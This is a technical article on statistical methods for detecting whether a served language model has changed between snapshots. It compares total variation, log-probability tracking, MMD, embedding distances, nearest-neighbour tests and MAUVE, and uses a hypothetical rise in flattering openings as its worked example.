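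The scale separates closely related models from others. Randomly chosen pairs of models had a median of 2.1 bits per byte, about five times that of the fine-tuned pairs. Two seeds whose error had jumped suddenly during training also stood out. But these figures can't serve as thresholds for chat, because the texts came from the Pile, a corpus of training text, and were not replies to prompts. Kishino and colleagues warn that their values depend on the texts. In the checkpoint comparisons, they removed the 3% of texts with the most erratic scores, the worst of which was a meaningless string of repeated symbols. A few strange replies could distort a comparison of snapshots in the same way.

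### Estimating total variation directly

Since Pinsker's bound is usually too loose, the analyst may prefer to estimate TV itself. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, do this with the same replies and the same scores. They rely on the identity

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}\right)\right]$$

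A reply contributes zero if it is at least as probable under Q as under P. Otherwise, it contributes the fraction of its probability that it lost. In the flattery example, flattering replies contribute zero and neutral ones contribute 1 − 0.85/0.95, or about 0.105. Since 95% of P's replies are neutral, the average is 0.10, which matches the drop in the probability of a neutral reply from 0.95 to 0.85.

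Each reply contributes between 0 and 1 to the TV estimate, which limits how many replies are needed. The formula in Price and colleagues' paper shows that 738 replies are enough to estimate TV to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however long the replies are. KL has no such limit, because a single reply can have an enormous log-ratio. Even a trivial difference in sampling settings can make KL infinite. If Q samples from its 30 most probable tokens at each step and P from its top 20, Q will eventually generate a reply that P can't, which makes D(Q‖P) infinite even though TV may barely change. However, TV between whole replies is not a sum of contributions from each token, so the analyst has to score complete replies.

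The saving in samples requires access to the token probabilities. Price and colleagues also consider an analyst who can choose any prefix but can only sample the next token. Their method then needs more queries, by a factor of roughly the reply's length times the number of candidate tokens at each step. For a 300-token reply with 20 candidates per step, the factor is 6,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. They don't know whether the extra dependence on length is avoidable.

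A served model can return slightly different probabilities for the same request depending on which other requests the server processes alongside it, so the estimated TV between a model and itself is greater than zero. Price and colleagues measured this effect in five Qwen models using different implementations of attention, one of the main calculations inside a language model. As they averaged more readings of the probabilities, the estimated TV between two settings that in fact ran the same code kept falling, along with the estimated TV between a model and itself. For two settings that ran different code, it settled at a positive value. The weights were identical in both cases, so a real distance between distributions doesn't prove that anyone has updated the model.

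### Detecting a change from one token

Analysts outside the company can rarely score whole replies, but some services return the log-probabilities of the most probable next tokens, usually 5 to 20 of them. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many model services, returned these log-probabilities. An endpoint is an address where a provider serves a particular model.

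An analyst sends the one-letter prompt "x", asks for a single token of output, and records the log-probabilities. The analyst does this ten times before and ten times after a suspected update, averages each token's log-probability within each group of ten requests, and takes the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. The analyst then uses a permutation test to check whether the difference is larger than the service's usual fluctuations.

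The paper tests the method on 290 altered copies of five open models, made with its TinyChange procedure. It measures success by the AUC, the probability that the gap is larger for an altered copy than for an unchanged model, where 0.5 is guessing. The one-letter prompt reached 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the test by Gao and colleagues, which compares sampled replies, and 0.878 for a comparison of scores on 100 algebra questions. The intervals around 0.915 and 0.878 overlap, so the one-letter prompt's advantage over the algebra questions is uncertain, but it is clearly cheaper. Hourly checks of GPT‑4.1 would cost $0.14 a year with the one-letter prompt, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the test on sampled replies.

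In these experiments, the method detected a single step of fine-tuning and the removal of about one weight in a thousand. It was less reliable at detecting LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, and so were the other methods. Longer prompts raised the AUC by only about 0.01. The letter "x" is unrelated to the fine-tuning conversations, but training on one subject usually changes weights that affect other subjects too.

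For services that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature T, the odds between two tokens are e^(g/T), where g is the gap between the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Suppose an update widens the gap from 0 to 0.01. At temperature 1, the favoured token's probability rises from 50% to 50.2%, which would take a huge sample to detect. At temperature 0.01, it rises to 73%. The paper proves that, as the temperature approaches zero, a tied prompt's sensitivity to almost any small change in the weights grows without limit, while the sensitivity of a prompt with a single top token falls to zero.

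To find prompts whose top first tokens are nearly tied in probability, the analyst sends many short random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that give more than one first token. For most of the commercial services tested, finding one took fewer than 1,500 requests. The analyst samples these prompts again later and checks whether the mix of first tokens has changed. On TinyChange, this method worked about as well as tracking log-probabilities and cost about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that needs only text.

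Both methods have also run on live services. Log-probability tracking covered 189 endpoints every hour for over four months. On 14 endpoints run by the provider Fireworks, it flagged nine changes, or 2.2 per endpoint per year. Chauvin writes in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that several of the changes found were undisclosed. The changes also included a drastic one that Together AI had announced. In January, it redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The tests on live services can't distinguish a replacement like this from a software upgrade that no user would notice, since either can trigger the alarm. The number of missed changes is also unknown, because no independent record of every change exists.

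### Divergence and visible change

Comparing token probabilities can detect almost any change to a model, but the size of the divergence is a poor guide to how much a reader would care. Suppose P always opens its replies with "Certainly" and Q always opens with "Of course". The TV is 1, ten times that of the flattery example, and KL is infinite. Then suppose a dangerous piece of medical advice goes from appearing in one reply in 10,000 under P to one in 1,000 under Q. That adds about 0.0007 nats to D(P‖Q), far less than the 3 nats from a few hundred slight shifts in word choice.

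The scores of individual replies help somewhat in finding out what changed. *Model-diff* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) generates texts that are probable under one model, scores them under both, and sorts them by the difference. It then repeats this with texts from the other model, because each model's texts show only what is probable under that model. Someone still has to read the texts with the largest differences and work out what they have in common.

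In the pure flattery example, sorting replies by log-ratio would put all the flattery at the top, because every flattering reply from Q has a log-ratio of 1.10 in Q's favour and every other reply has −0.11. But a real update would also change word choice. With the 300 slight shifts described above, the log-ratios would have a standard deviation of about 2.4, twice the gap between flattering and neutral replies. Among the tenth of replies with the highest log-ratios, about 28% would flatter, compared with 15% of all replies from Q. A reader who wasn't looking for flattery could easily miss it, but token-by-token disagreement, averaged over many replies, would still be largest at the opening.

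## Measuring distance between strings and between embeddings

Someone who has the replies but not their token probabilities can still compare how alike the replies are. If two snapshots are identical, two replies from the same snapshot will on average be no more alike than one reply from each. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance based on how much more alike replies from the same snapshot are, on average, than replies from different snapshots.

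### From average features to a test

Let φ(y) be a list of numbers, called features, that describes a reply y. MMD compares the average features of the two snapshots:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\big\|\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[\phi(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[\phi(y)]\big\|^2$$

Some papers give the name MMD to the square root of this quantity. Gao and colleagues use the squared form, as do the figures below. Multiplying out the square leaves only products of two replies' features. That product is the kernel k(y, y′), which scores how similar the two replies are:

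$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

For the flattery example, let the kernel be 1 if both openings flatter or neither does, and 0 otherwise. Two older replies match 90.5% of the time, two newer ones 74.5%, and an older and a newer one 81.5%. The MMD is therefore 0.905 + 0.745 − 2 × 0.815 = 0.02. Comparing the average features gives the same result. With one feature marking flattering openings and another marking neutral ones, each average moves by 0.10, so the MMD is 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02.

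With N replies y from the older snapshot and N replies y′ from the newer one, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\big[k(y_i,y_j)+k(y'_i,y'_j)\big]-\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}k(y_i,y'_j)$$

The first sum leaves out pairs of a reply with itself, because they always match and would make each snapshot's replies look too similar. With those pairs left out, the estimate averages zero when nothing has changed, so individual estimates are often negative.

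Suppose we sample 20 replies from each snapshot, and flattering openings appear in one of the older replies and three of the newer ones, which are exactly the true rates. Then 171 of the 190 pairs of older replies match, as do 139 of the 190 pairs of newer replies and 326 of the 400 mixed pairs. The estimate is 0.0016, less than a tenth of the true value of 0.02. The formula in effect subtracts the gap that chance would produce on average, which with so few replies is nearly the whole observed gap.

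A permutation test leads to the same conclusion. About 60% of random shuffles of the 40 replies (within each prompt, if there are several) give a value at least as large as the observed one. With 200 replies from each snapshot and the same rates, fewer than 1 in 500 shuffles do.

### What the kernel counts as similar

Real replies aren't labelled for flattery, so the analyst has to choose a kernel that works on text. The strictest kernel gives 1 to identical texts and 0 to all others, and in principle it detects any difference between P and Q. But if each opening in the flattery example can precede 1,000 equally likely bodies, all three matching rates fall by a factor of 1,000, and so does the MMD. Another kernel counts every string of tokens that two replies share, and its MMD is also zero only if P = Q. Gao and colleagues found it so slow that they ran 20 simulations with it instead of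 100.

They had the most success with the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. With this kernel, the MMD adds up the squared differences between the snapshots' probabilities for each token at each position, so it ignores how tokens combine. Suppose that snapshot P answers "very good" or "not bad", half the time each, and snapshot Q answers "very bad" or "not good", also half the time each. The Hamming MMD is zero because each word is equally common at its position in both snapshots, even though P's answers are favourable and Q's are unfavourable.

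The Hamming kernel also depends on alignment. For example, replies to a single prompt might share a 40-token body that follows either a neutral opening of five tokens or a flattering one. If the flattering opening also has five tokens, the two texts differ in five positions. If it has ten, it shifts the body by five positions, and the texts differ in all 50 positions (counting the padding that fills out the shorter text). The MMD becomes ten times as large, though the flattery is no more frequent. A compliment at the end of a reply would not shift the body.

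Edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, avoids this problem. Gao and colleagues tried it with the kernel e^(−distance), but it detected far less. This is probably because the kernel is close to zero unless two replies differ by only a few edits, so it behaves much like exact matching.

The kernel can also carry the matching of prompts. Gao and colleagues multiply the similarity of two replies by 1 if they answer the same prompt and by 0 if they don't:

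$$k\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\mathbf{1}\{x=x'\}\;\tilde k(y,y')$$

Pairs of replies to different prompts then contribute nothing. If all prompts are equally frequent, the result is proportional to the average of the MMDs for each prompt. In the earlier example, the snapshot's flattery rose by ten points on half of the prompts and fell by ten on the rest. With the matching kernel for openings, its pooled MMD is zero, but the MMD for each prompt is 0.02. These values are squares, so they can't cancel when averaged. Each snapshot needs at least two replies to each prompt, because a single reply can't form a pair within its snapshot.

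### How sensitive the Hamming test is

Gao and colleagues measured the power of this test on known changes. They took 25 random 100-character passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked a model to continue each one for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. They then used the test to distinguish five open models from altered versions. Some versions stored their weights at lower precision, and others carried a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of tokens that makes the text recognisable later. With an average of ten replies per prompt from each of the two models compared, the median power was 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

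Results varied widely around the median. For Llama 3 8B, the Hamming test detected the watermark every time, 4-bit storage 93% of the time and 8-bit storage 79% of the time. Exact matching detected the same three changes only 4% to 5% of the time, no better than the false alarm rate. But for Gemma 2 9B, the Hamming test detected 4-bit storage only 12% of the time. It was also weak at detecting 16-bit storage, where other tests reached full power with enough replies. Gao and colleagues suspect that this change affects the replies in ways the Hamming kernel doesn't capture.

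An outsider usually receives text without token boundaries, so has to compare characters. Comparing characters lowered the power for Llama 3 8B to 62%, 38% and 30%. With fifty replies per prompt, all three were back above 95%.

Fine-tuning is more like the change between two snapshots. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples at a low learning rate, once on more Wikipedia passages and once on programming tasks. After one pass through the data (42 optimization steps), the test had over 50% power to detect either change on the Wikipedia prompts. Training on Wikipedia was easier to detect, but training on code also changed how the model continued Wikipedia articles.

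*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied the same test with weaker results. On smaller models with compressed weights, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%. On larger ones, power fell when only some of the replies came from the altered model. The formula for MMD explains why mixing hides a change so well. If a share s of the replies changes, the average features move by s times the full amount, so the squared distance shrinks to s² of its full value. The flattery example is such a mixture, and its MMD is about 1% of the MMD between the older snapshot and one that flatters in every reply.

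This test doesn't show whether a change matters. With the weights unchanged, it detected a change in temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 at least 97% of the time. Replacing "Certainly" with "Of course" would count as much as replacing "safe" with "deadly" if both affected the same number of positions. On a set of coding problems, the Hamming MMD between versions of a model accounted for about 39% of the variance in the gap between their accuracies. But it did not show which version was better, and some pairs had a large MMD only because the two versions failed in different ways.

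### Distances between embeddings

An embedding is meant to put replies with similar content close together even when they share few words. "Great question!" and "What a good thing to ask!" have almost no tokens in common, but a suitable encoder would give them similar vectors. The analyst embeds every reply with the same encoder, then measures the distance between the set of vectors from the older snapshot and the set from the newer one. Below, u is the embedding of an older reply and v is the embedding of a newer one.

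The Fréchet distance summarises each cloud by its mean m and its covariance matrix C, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together:

$$F=\|m_P-m_Q\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\big(C_P+C_Q-2(C_PC_Q)^{1/2}\big)$$

With a single coordinate, this is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

Energy distance compares average distances between and within the clouds:

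$$E=2\,\mathbb{E}\|u-v\|-\mathbb{E}\|u-u'\|-\mathbb{E}\|v-v'\|$$

It has the same form as MMD, with distance in place of similarity. MMD itself needs a kernel for vectors, most often the Gaussian kernel, where h is a width that the analyst sets:

$$k(u,v)=e^{-\|u-v\|^2/(2h^2)}$$

The Wasserstein distance is the least movement that would turn one cloud into the other. That is expensive to compute in many dimensions but easy in one, where the analyst sorts both samples and pairs the values by rank. The sliced version projects all the embeddings onto a random direction ξ, does this, and averages over many directions:

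$$SW^2=\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(a_{(i)}-b_{(i)}\big)^2\Big]$$

Here a and b are the projected embeddings of the two snapshots, sorted from lowest to highest.

To see how these distances differ, suppose the embedding has just one coordinate, which measures warmth. Half of the older snapshot's replies are slightly cool (−1) and half are slightly warm (+1). Three quarters of the newer snapshot's replies are neutral (0), an eighth are icy (−2) and an eighth are gushing (+2). Both sets of replies have a mean warmth of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

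| Distance | Value | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | 0 | anything beyond means and covariances |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel, h = 1 | 0.15 | differences on a much smaller scale than h |
| Energy | 0.63 | small shifts among widely spread replies |
| Wasserstein, squared | 1 | small shifts in one of many directions |

The values are on different scales, so only the zero can be compared with the rest. The Fréchet distance is zero, which indicates no change, even though a quarter of the newer replies are more extreme than any from the older snapshot. The MMD depends heavily on the width h. At h = 10 it falls below one ten-millionth because almost all pairs of replies count as nearly identical.

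The Fréchet distance is also unreliable for small samples, because a covariance matrix for 768 coordinates has about 295,000 separate entries, too many to estimate accurately from a few hundred replies. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOL* that the version used for images is biased in finite samples and typically needs large ones. Fréchet and Wasserstein distances are both above zero even for two samples from the same snapshot, so they mean little without a same-snapshot control of the same size. Energy distance and MMD average zero for two such samples if the analyst excludes comparisons of a reply with itself.

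### How topic hides tone

Embeddings mostly reflect what a text is about, so a change of tone may move an embedding much less than a change of topic does. Suppose an encoder gives two coordinates, one for topic and one for tone. A neutral reply about bread is at (0, 0) and a flattering one at (0, 1). A neutral reply about tax is at (20, 0) and a flattering one at (20, 1).

Two replies about bread that differ in flattery are 1 apart. A neutral reply about bread is 20 from a neutral reply about tax and 20.02 from a flattering one. So flattery adds 1 to the distance between replies on the same topic but very little to the distance between replies on different topics. For the bread prompt alone, the energy distance between the snapshots is 0.02. Pooling replies on 100 topics, all 20 apart from each other, gives an energy distance of 0.0007, nearly 30 times smaller, because 99% of the pairs are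 then replies on different topics.

The problem would be worse if each snapshot had answered its own random draw of 100 prompts about bread and tax. The average topic coordinates would typically differ by about 1.4 by chance, while the real change in tone moves the average tone coordinate by 0.10.

Comparing replies only within prompts restores the value of 0.02, however many topics there are. This is simple with MMD and energy distance, since both consist of averages over pairs. The Fréchet distance would need a covariance matrix for every prompt. A workable substitute is to average the embeddings of all replies to each prompt, from both snapshots together, subtract that average from each of those embeddings, and pool the results across prompts. In the example, this removes the topic coordinate and keeps the shift of 0.10 in tone. It would not keep a shift in the average that went up on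 some prompts and down on others.

Replies to the same prompt also vary in content. Two replies about bread, one citing the yeast as the problem and the other the oven, may have embeddings that are further apart than those of a flattering and a neutral reply that both cite the yeast. Comparing replies prompt by prompt can't remove this variation, so the encoder has to give tone enough weight.

### Choosing an encoder

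Many encoders are themselves language models, which compute a vector, called a hidden state, at every token. The analyst has to turn these vectors into a representation of the whole reply, and Kornhardt and colleagues compare three ways to do this.

One way to represent a text as a single vector is to keep only the hidden state at the last token. In a model that processes text from left to right, this state depends on the entire text, and Kornhardt and colleagues cite a proof that two different texts almost never get exactly the same one. But the two vectors can still be very close together. When Kornhardt and colleagues replaced random tokens near the start of their texts, a MAUVE score based on last-token states did not detect the damage. Such a score may therefore also miss flattery at the start of replies.

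Mean pooling averages the hidden states, giving every position the same weight. The states of a ten-token compliment therefore make up a thirtieth of the average for a 300-token reply, though the compliment can also affect later states. The average doesn't capture how spread out the states are, so two replies can have the same average even if one's states lie close together and the other's lie far apart.

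The remaining option is to keep all the hidden states, which makes each reply a cloud of vectors and each snapshot a collection of clouds. Kornhardt and colleagues' distance, SOL, compares such collections by slicing twice:

1. Project every hidden state of every reply onto a random direction, and sort the resulting numbers within each reply.
2. Multiply each reply's sorted numbers by a random smooth weighting function and average them, which leaves one number per reply.
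3. Sort these numbers for each snapshot, pair them by rank, and average the squared differences.
4. Repeat with many directions and weighting functions, average the results, take the square root and multiply it by the square root of the number of coordinates.

If the weighting function is constant, step 2 gives the projected average of the hidden states, so mean pooling is a special case. The other weighting functions add information about the shape of each cloud. Kornhardt and colleagues prove that the exact distance between two sets of texts is zero only if the sets are the same, as long as different texts get different last states.

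SOL measures how far model-written text is from human text. With Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model, as the encoder, two separate sets of real web pages were 2.1 apart, while text from an ordinary left-to-right model was 22.2 from the real pages. These values apply only to that encoder. In a comparison of eight versions of GPT‑2 that human raters had already ranked, SOL's ranking of how human-like the texts were correlated with the raters' ranking at 0.95 or higher. MAUVE's ranking, with the same encoder, correlated at 0.88 or higher. When both used the older GPT‑2 Large as the encoder, the figures were 0.88 for SOL and 0.86 for MAUVE. With only eight systems compared, the choice of encoder seems to have mattered about as much as the choice of distance.

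Each of Dream's hidden states depends on the text both before and after it, and Kornhardt and colleagues chose Dream partly because it responds more evenly to changes at different positions. For flattering openings, this evenness may matter more than the correlation with human ratings. Computing the hidden states of 5,000 texts took only about six minutes on one graphics card with Dream and just over a minute with GPT‑2 Large. Kornhardt and colleagues recommend 5,000 texts per side, and the replies of two snapshots of one model are probably much closer together than a model's text and web text. It is therefore unclear how well SOL would work with ten replies per prompt.

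Encoders built for search are an alternative that is small and easy to get. Their developers train them to give similar vectors to texts with similar meaning, so that a question ends up near its answer. Kornhardt and colleagues object that this teaches an encoder to ignore minor variations in wording. A good search encoder should therefore ignore a compliment added before an otherwise identical answer.

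Style encoders are meant to capture how a text is written more than what it is about. Researchers usually train them on texts whose authors are known, so that texts by one person on different subjects get similar vectors and texts by different people on the same subject get different ones. The encoder therefore has to rely on habits such as punctuation, contractions and sentence length. This makes style encoders suitable for measuring changes of style. It is less clear that they suit flattery, which any author can use, and there is little reason to expect them to capture values. The same writer could easily have written both replies about the colleague's expenses, "Talk to him first" and "Report it".

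An analyst can test whether an encoder detects flattery by adding a flattering sentence to some neutral replies and comparing how far each embedding moves with the usual distance between two replies to the same prompt. If the added sentence moves a reply by 0.02 and two ordinary replies are 0.5 apart, another encoder is worth trying. The same test with added changes of style and values will often favour different encoders, and the analyst can then use more than one and correct for the extra tests.

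### Counting nearest neighbours

Some tests ignore the size of distances and use only their order. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, call one sample the reference and the other the query, pool the two, and find the nearest neighbour of each reference point. The test statistic is the number of these neighbours that also belong to the reference sample. (A version with several neighbours per point works the same way.) For n₁ reference points out of n in total, the expected count when nothing has changed is

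$$\frac{n_1(n_1-1)}{n-1}$$

With 250 points on each side, that is about 125. A much higher count shows that the reference points keep to themselves.

This approach handles differences in topic better than pooled averages do. In the bread-and-tax example, the nearest neighbour of a reply about bread is another reply about bread, so the test mostly compares replies on the same topic. It still needs many replies to detect a small change in a rate. In the flattery example, even if flattering replies always had flattering neighbours, an older reply's neighbour would come from the older snapshot 51.4% of the time instead of 50%. Zakharov and colleagues' variance formula implies that detecting this difference with 80% power takes at least 4,000 replies from each snapshot, compared with 110 for a direct count of flattery.

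Zakharov and colleagues tested ASK-NN on artificial data with 250 points in each sample and between 2 and 2,500 dimensions. When the two samples had different means, MMD and a classical test of means did better than ASK-NN. When the query sample was more spread out than the reference, ASK-NN did best, followed by MMD. An older test that also counts the query points whose neighbours are query points lost nearly all its power.

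The geometry of many dimensions explains that failure. Points from the narrow sample lie near the centre, so they are the nearest neighbours of nearly all points, including those from the wide sample. All 250 narrow points have a narrow nearest neighbour, and almost none of the 250 wide points has a wide one. In total, about 250 points have a nearest neighbour from their own sample, which is the number expected in the older test when nothing has changed. ASK-NN counts only the narrow reference points and detects the change, because it finds 250 such points when 125 would be expected with no change.

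But by the same reasoning, ASK-NN may miss a change if the newer snapshot is the narrow one. With the older, wider snapshot as the reference, the count would fall towards zero, and ASK-NN rejects only when the count is high. Zakharov and colleagues didn't test this case. An analyst who worries that an update has made replies more uniform should also run the test with the newer snapshot as the reference.

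On real text, the test used a search encoder to distinguish scientific abstracts written by people from ones written by GPT‑4. The formula for the false-alarm rate was unreliable here, so Zakharov and colleagues had to shuffle the labels to keep the rate near 5%. They also used the statistic to find answers that a given source didn't support, by comparing the hidden states of the prompt with those of the answer. Its AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.78 across six combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.53 to 0.73 for MMD. Neither task resembles a comparison of snapshots, where the two sets of text are likely to be much more alike.

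### Loss of variety

An update can make replies more uniform without making any single reply worse. Suppose the older snapshot chooses equally among five equally friendly openings and the newer one uses only one of them. A judge who rates each reply for friendliness gives both snapshots the same average. With a kernel that scores 1 if two openings are identical and 0 otherwise, the average similarity is 0.2 within the older snapshot, 1 within the newer one and 0.2 between them. The MMD is 0.2 + 1 − 0.4 = 0.8.

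The average rating doesn't detect when replies repeat one another more, because each reply is rated separately. MMD and energy distance detect this by comparing pairs of replies directly. Fréchet and Wasserstein distances detect the loss of variety because the embeddings become less spread out.

Kornhardt and colleagues show how badly per-text averages can mislead. They took two sets of 3,000 real web texts and gradually replaced one set with copies of a single text. The average variety of tokens within each text barely changed. Perplexity, which measures how surprising the texts are to a reference model, fell from 14.1 to 8.9, and lower usually counts as better. SOL rose sharply. Judged by token variety and perplexity, both common scores, 3,000 identical texts were as varied as real writing and of better quality.

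Another experiment began with a mixture of world news and sports articles. SOL increased both when the sports articles were removed and when articles on two other topics were added. A distance of this kind therefore detects a change in variety but doesn't show whether variety rose or fell. For MMD, the analyst can easily tell which happened from the terms of the formula, and should report them separately. In the example of the five openings, similarity within the newer snapshot is five times as high as within the older one, which suggests repetition.

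Replies to the same prompt can become less varied while replies across prompts remain diverse. A snapshot that always gave the same answer to a given question would still produce varied replies to a set of questions about bread, tax and poetry. Detecting the lack of variety requires sampling several replies to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues print three continuations of one passage from a service run by Perplexity, and all three give the same publisher and year for a book. Continuations from the weights Meta released differ in those details. They read this as a sign that the service samples from a narrower distribution than the released weights do.

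## Computing and reading a MAUVE score

MAUVE also starts from embeddings, but it compares counts instead of distances. The analyst sorts the replies from both snapshots into shared clusters and compares how often each snapshot's replies fall into each cluster. The score ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means no measured difference. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *MAUVE*.

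### From two sets of replies to one number

The steps below give the original default values:

1. Collect the same number of texts from each side (5,000).
2. Turn each text into one vector, the hidden state of GPT‑2 Large at the last token.
3. Put the vectors from both sides together and run k‑means, a procedure that divides them into k groups of nearby vectors (k = 500).
4. Count what share of each side's texts falls into each cluster. This gives two histograms, p for the older snapshot and q for the newer one.
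5. Mix the two histograms in varying proportions and compute the KL divergence from each histogram to each mixture.
6. Plot the results as a curve and take the area under it.

For a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1, the mixture and its point on the curve are

$$r_\lambda=\lambda p+(1-\lambda)q,\qquad \Big(e^{-c\,D(q\,\|\,r_\lambda)},\ e^{-c\,D(p\,\|\,r_\lambda)}\Big)$$

Here c is a scaling constant, 5 by default. The mixtures keep the divergences finite even when a cluster holds replies from only one snapshot.

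Suppose there are only two clusters, with p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.6, 0.4). At λ = 0.5 the mixture is (0.55, 0.45), and the two divergences are

$$D(q\,\|\,r)=0.6\ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.55}+0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.45}\approx0.0051$$

$$D(p\,\|\,r)=0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.55}+0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.45}\approx0.0050$$

Multiplying each by −5 and exponentiating gives the point (0.975, 0.975). Other values of λ give the rest of the curve, which runs from (0.90, 1) to (1, 0.90). Extending it straight to the axes and measuring the area underneath gives a MAUVE score of about 0.998.

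That score is very close to 1 for a shift of ten percentage points. When the histograms differ only a little, the score is roughly 1 − c²D²/6, where D is the KL divergence between them. D grows with the square of the shift, so the shortfall from 1 grows with the fourth power of the shift. Halving the shift, to q = (0.55, 0.45), reduces the shortfall from 0.0016 to 0.0001.

The score's scale depends on the constant c. If the two snapshots shared no clusters, the score would be 0.5 with c = 1 and 0.004 with c = 5. Pillutla and colleagues chose 5 because it gave readable values for both good and bad text, so a score can only be interpreted relative to that choice, and 0.95 does not mean that 95% of the replies are alike.

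### A score made for human text

Pillutla and colleagues wanted to measure how close a model's text comes to human writing. A model can go wrong by producing text that people would hardly ever write, such as endless repetition, or by failing to produce text that people do write. Each coordinate of the curve reflects one of these errors. Human text is the standard, so a lower score means a worse model.

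When MAUVE compares two snapshots of one model, neither is the reference, so a low score means only that their replies differ. The score also has no direction, because swapping P and Q reflects the curve across its diagonal and leaves the area under it unchanged. The ends of the curve do depend on direction. One end depends only on D(q‖p), which is more sensitive to new kinds of reply, and the other depends only on D(p‖q), which is more sensitive to suppressed kinds. An analyst who reports MAUVE for snapshots would do well to report both ends too.

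The differences are also likely to be much smaller. In the original experiments, text from the smallest GPT‑2 model scored 0.878 against human web text and text from the largest scored 0.940, while repetitive text from greedy decoding scored 0.016. Replies from two successive snapshots of a chat model probably resemble each other more than GPT‑2's text resembles human text, so they would score near 1, where differences in the text hardly change the score.

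The main evidence for MAUVE doesn't carry over either. Pillutla and colleagues had 214 crowd workers compare continuations of web text from eight combinations of model and sampling method, plus the human originals. MAUVE's ranking of the eight correlated with the workers' rankings at 0.95 for how human-like the text was, 0.86 for how sensible and 0.81 for how interesting. These are good results, but they concern the overall quality of GPT‑2's writing, and the study didn't ask the workers about tone or values.

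### What the clusters discard

If an analyst could compute MAUVE from the full distributions over texts, it would equal 1 only when P = Q. Clustering removes that guarantee. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, write out what gets lost. Because each text belongs to exactly one cluster, the probability of a text is the probability of its cluster times the probability of the text within that cluster. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the KL divergence splits in two:

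$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\underbrace{\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}}_{\text{between clusters}}+\underbrace{\sum_j p_j\,D\big(P(\cdot\,|\,j)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\,|\,j)\big)}_{\text{within clusters}}$$

Here p_j and q_j are the shares of the snapshots' replies in cluster j, and P(· | j) is the distribution of the older snapshot's replies inside that cluster. MAUVE uses only the histograms, so it discards the second term.

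The flattery example has a total of 0.051 to divide. Suppose first that the clusters follow topic, with one for bread, one for tax and so on, and that flattery rises from 5% to 15% in each. Each topic's share of replies is the same for both snapshots, so the histograms are identical, the whole 0.051 falls within clusters, and MAUVE is exactly 1. MAUVE would still be 1 if flattery rose only in replies about poetry, because the prompts fix how many replies are about poetry.

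| What the clusters follow | KL between clusters | KL within clusters | MAUVE with unlimited replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery, without error | 0.051 | 0 | 0.987 |
| Flattery, but 20% of flattering and 10% of neutral replies misplaced | 0.017 | 0.034 | 0.999 |
| Topic | 0 | 0.051 | 1 |

Even the ideal clusters in the first row give 0.987 for a rate that has tripled.

Pimentel and colleagues also found that the cluster shares don't work as a stand-in for the probabilities of texts. They took 5,000 texts from each of four GPT‑2 models and compared two rough estimates of each text's probability with the true one. A simple model of five-word sequences, fitted to those few texts, produced much the same ranking as the true probabilities. The cluster shares were negatively correlated with the true probabilities for all four models.

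Yet MAUVE agrees with human ratings because of its clusters. Pimentel and colleagues computed five divergences, including ordinary KL and MAUVE's area, once from word-sequence models and once from clusters. All five agreed better with the crowd workers' ratings when computed from clusters, and two older divergences did slightly better than MAUVE's area. The curve therefore seems to matter little compared with what the clusters respond to.

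### What the clusters respond to

Pimentel and colleagues learned clusters from general web text and tried to predict properties of other texts from their cluster alone. They gave each cluster the most common label among its training examples, then applied these labels to new texts. With many clusters, this distinguished positive from negative restaurant and shop reviews fairly well. It was poor at identifying which of 46 journalists had written an article, or which of 20 discussion groups a post came from. When they learned the clusters from the articles or posts themselves, predictions of author and topic became reasonably accurate. The embeddings therefore contained this information, but the clusters learned from web text did not group texts by author or topic.

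They also altered texts directly. They compared 2,500 human-written web articles with another 2,500, which they changed in one way at a time:

- Removing every "a", "an" and "the" barely moved the divergences. By all of them, the texts without articles were closer to the human reference than GPT‑2's best output was.
- Cutting each text to a third of its length moved them more.
- Exchanging the first halves of texts, so that each one changed subject in the middle, also had a noticeable effect.
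- Removing all stopwords (frequent words such as "that" and "so") or shuffling the words had a very large effect.

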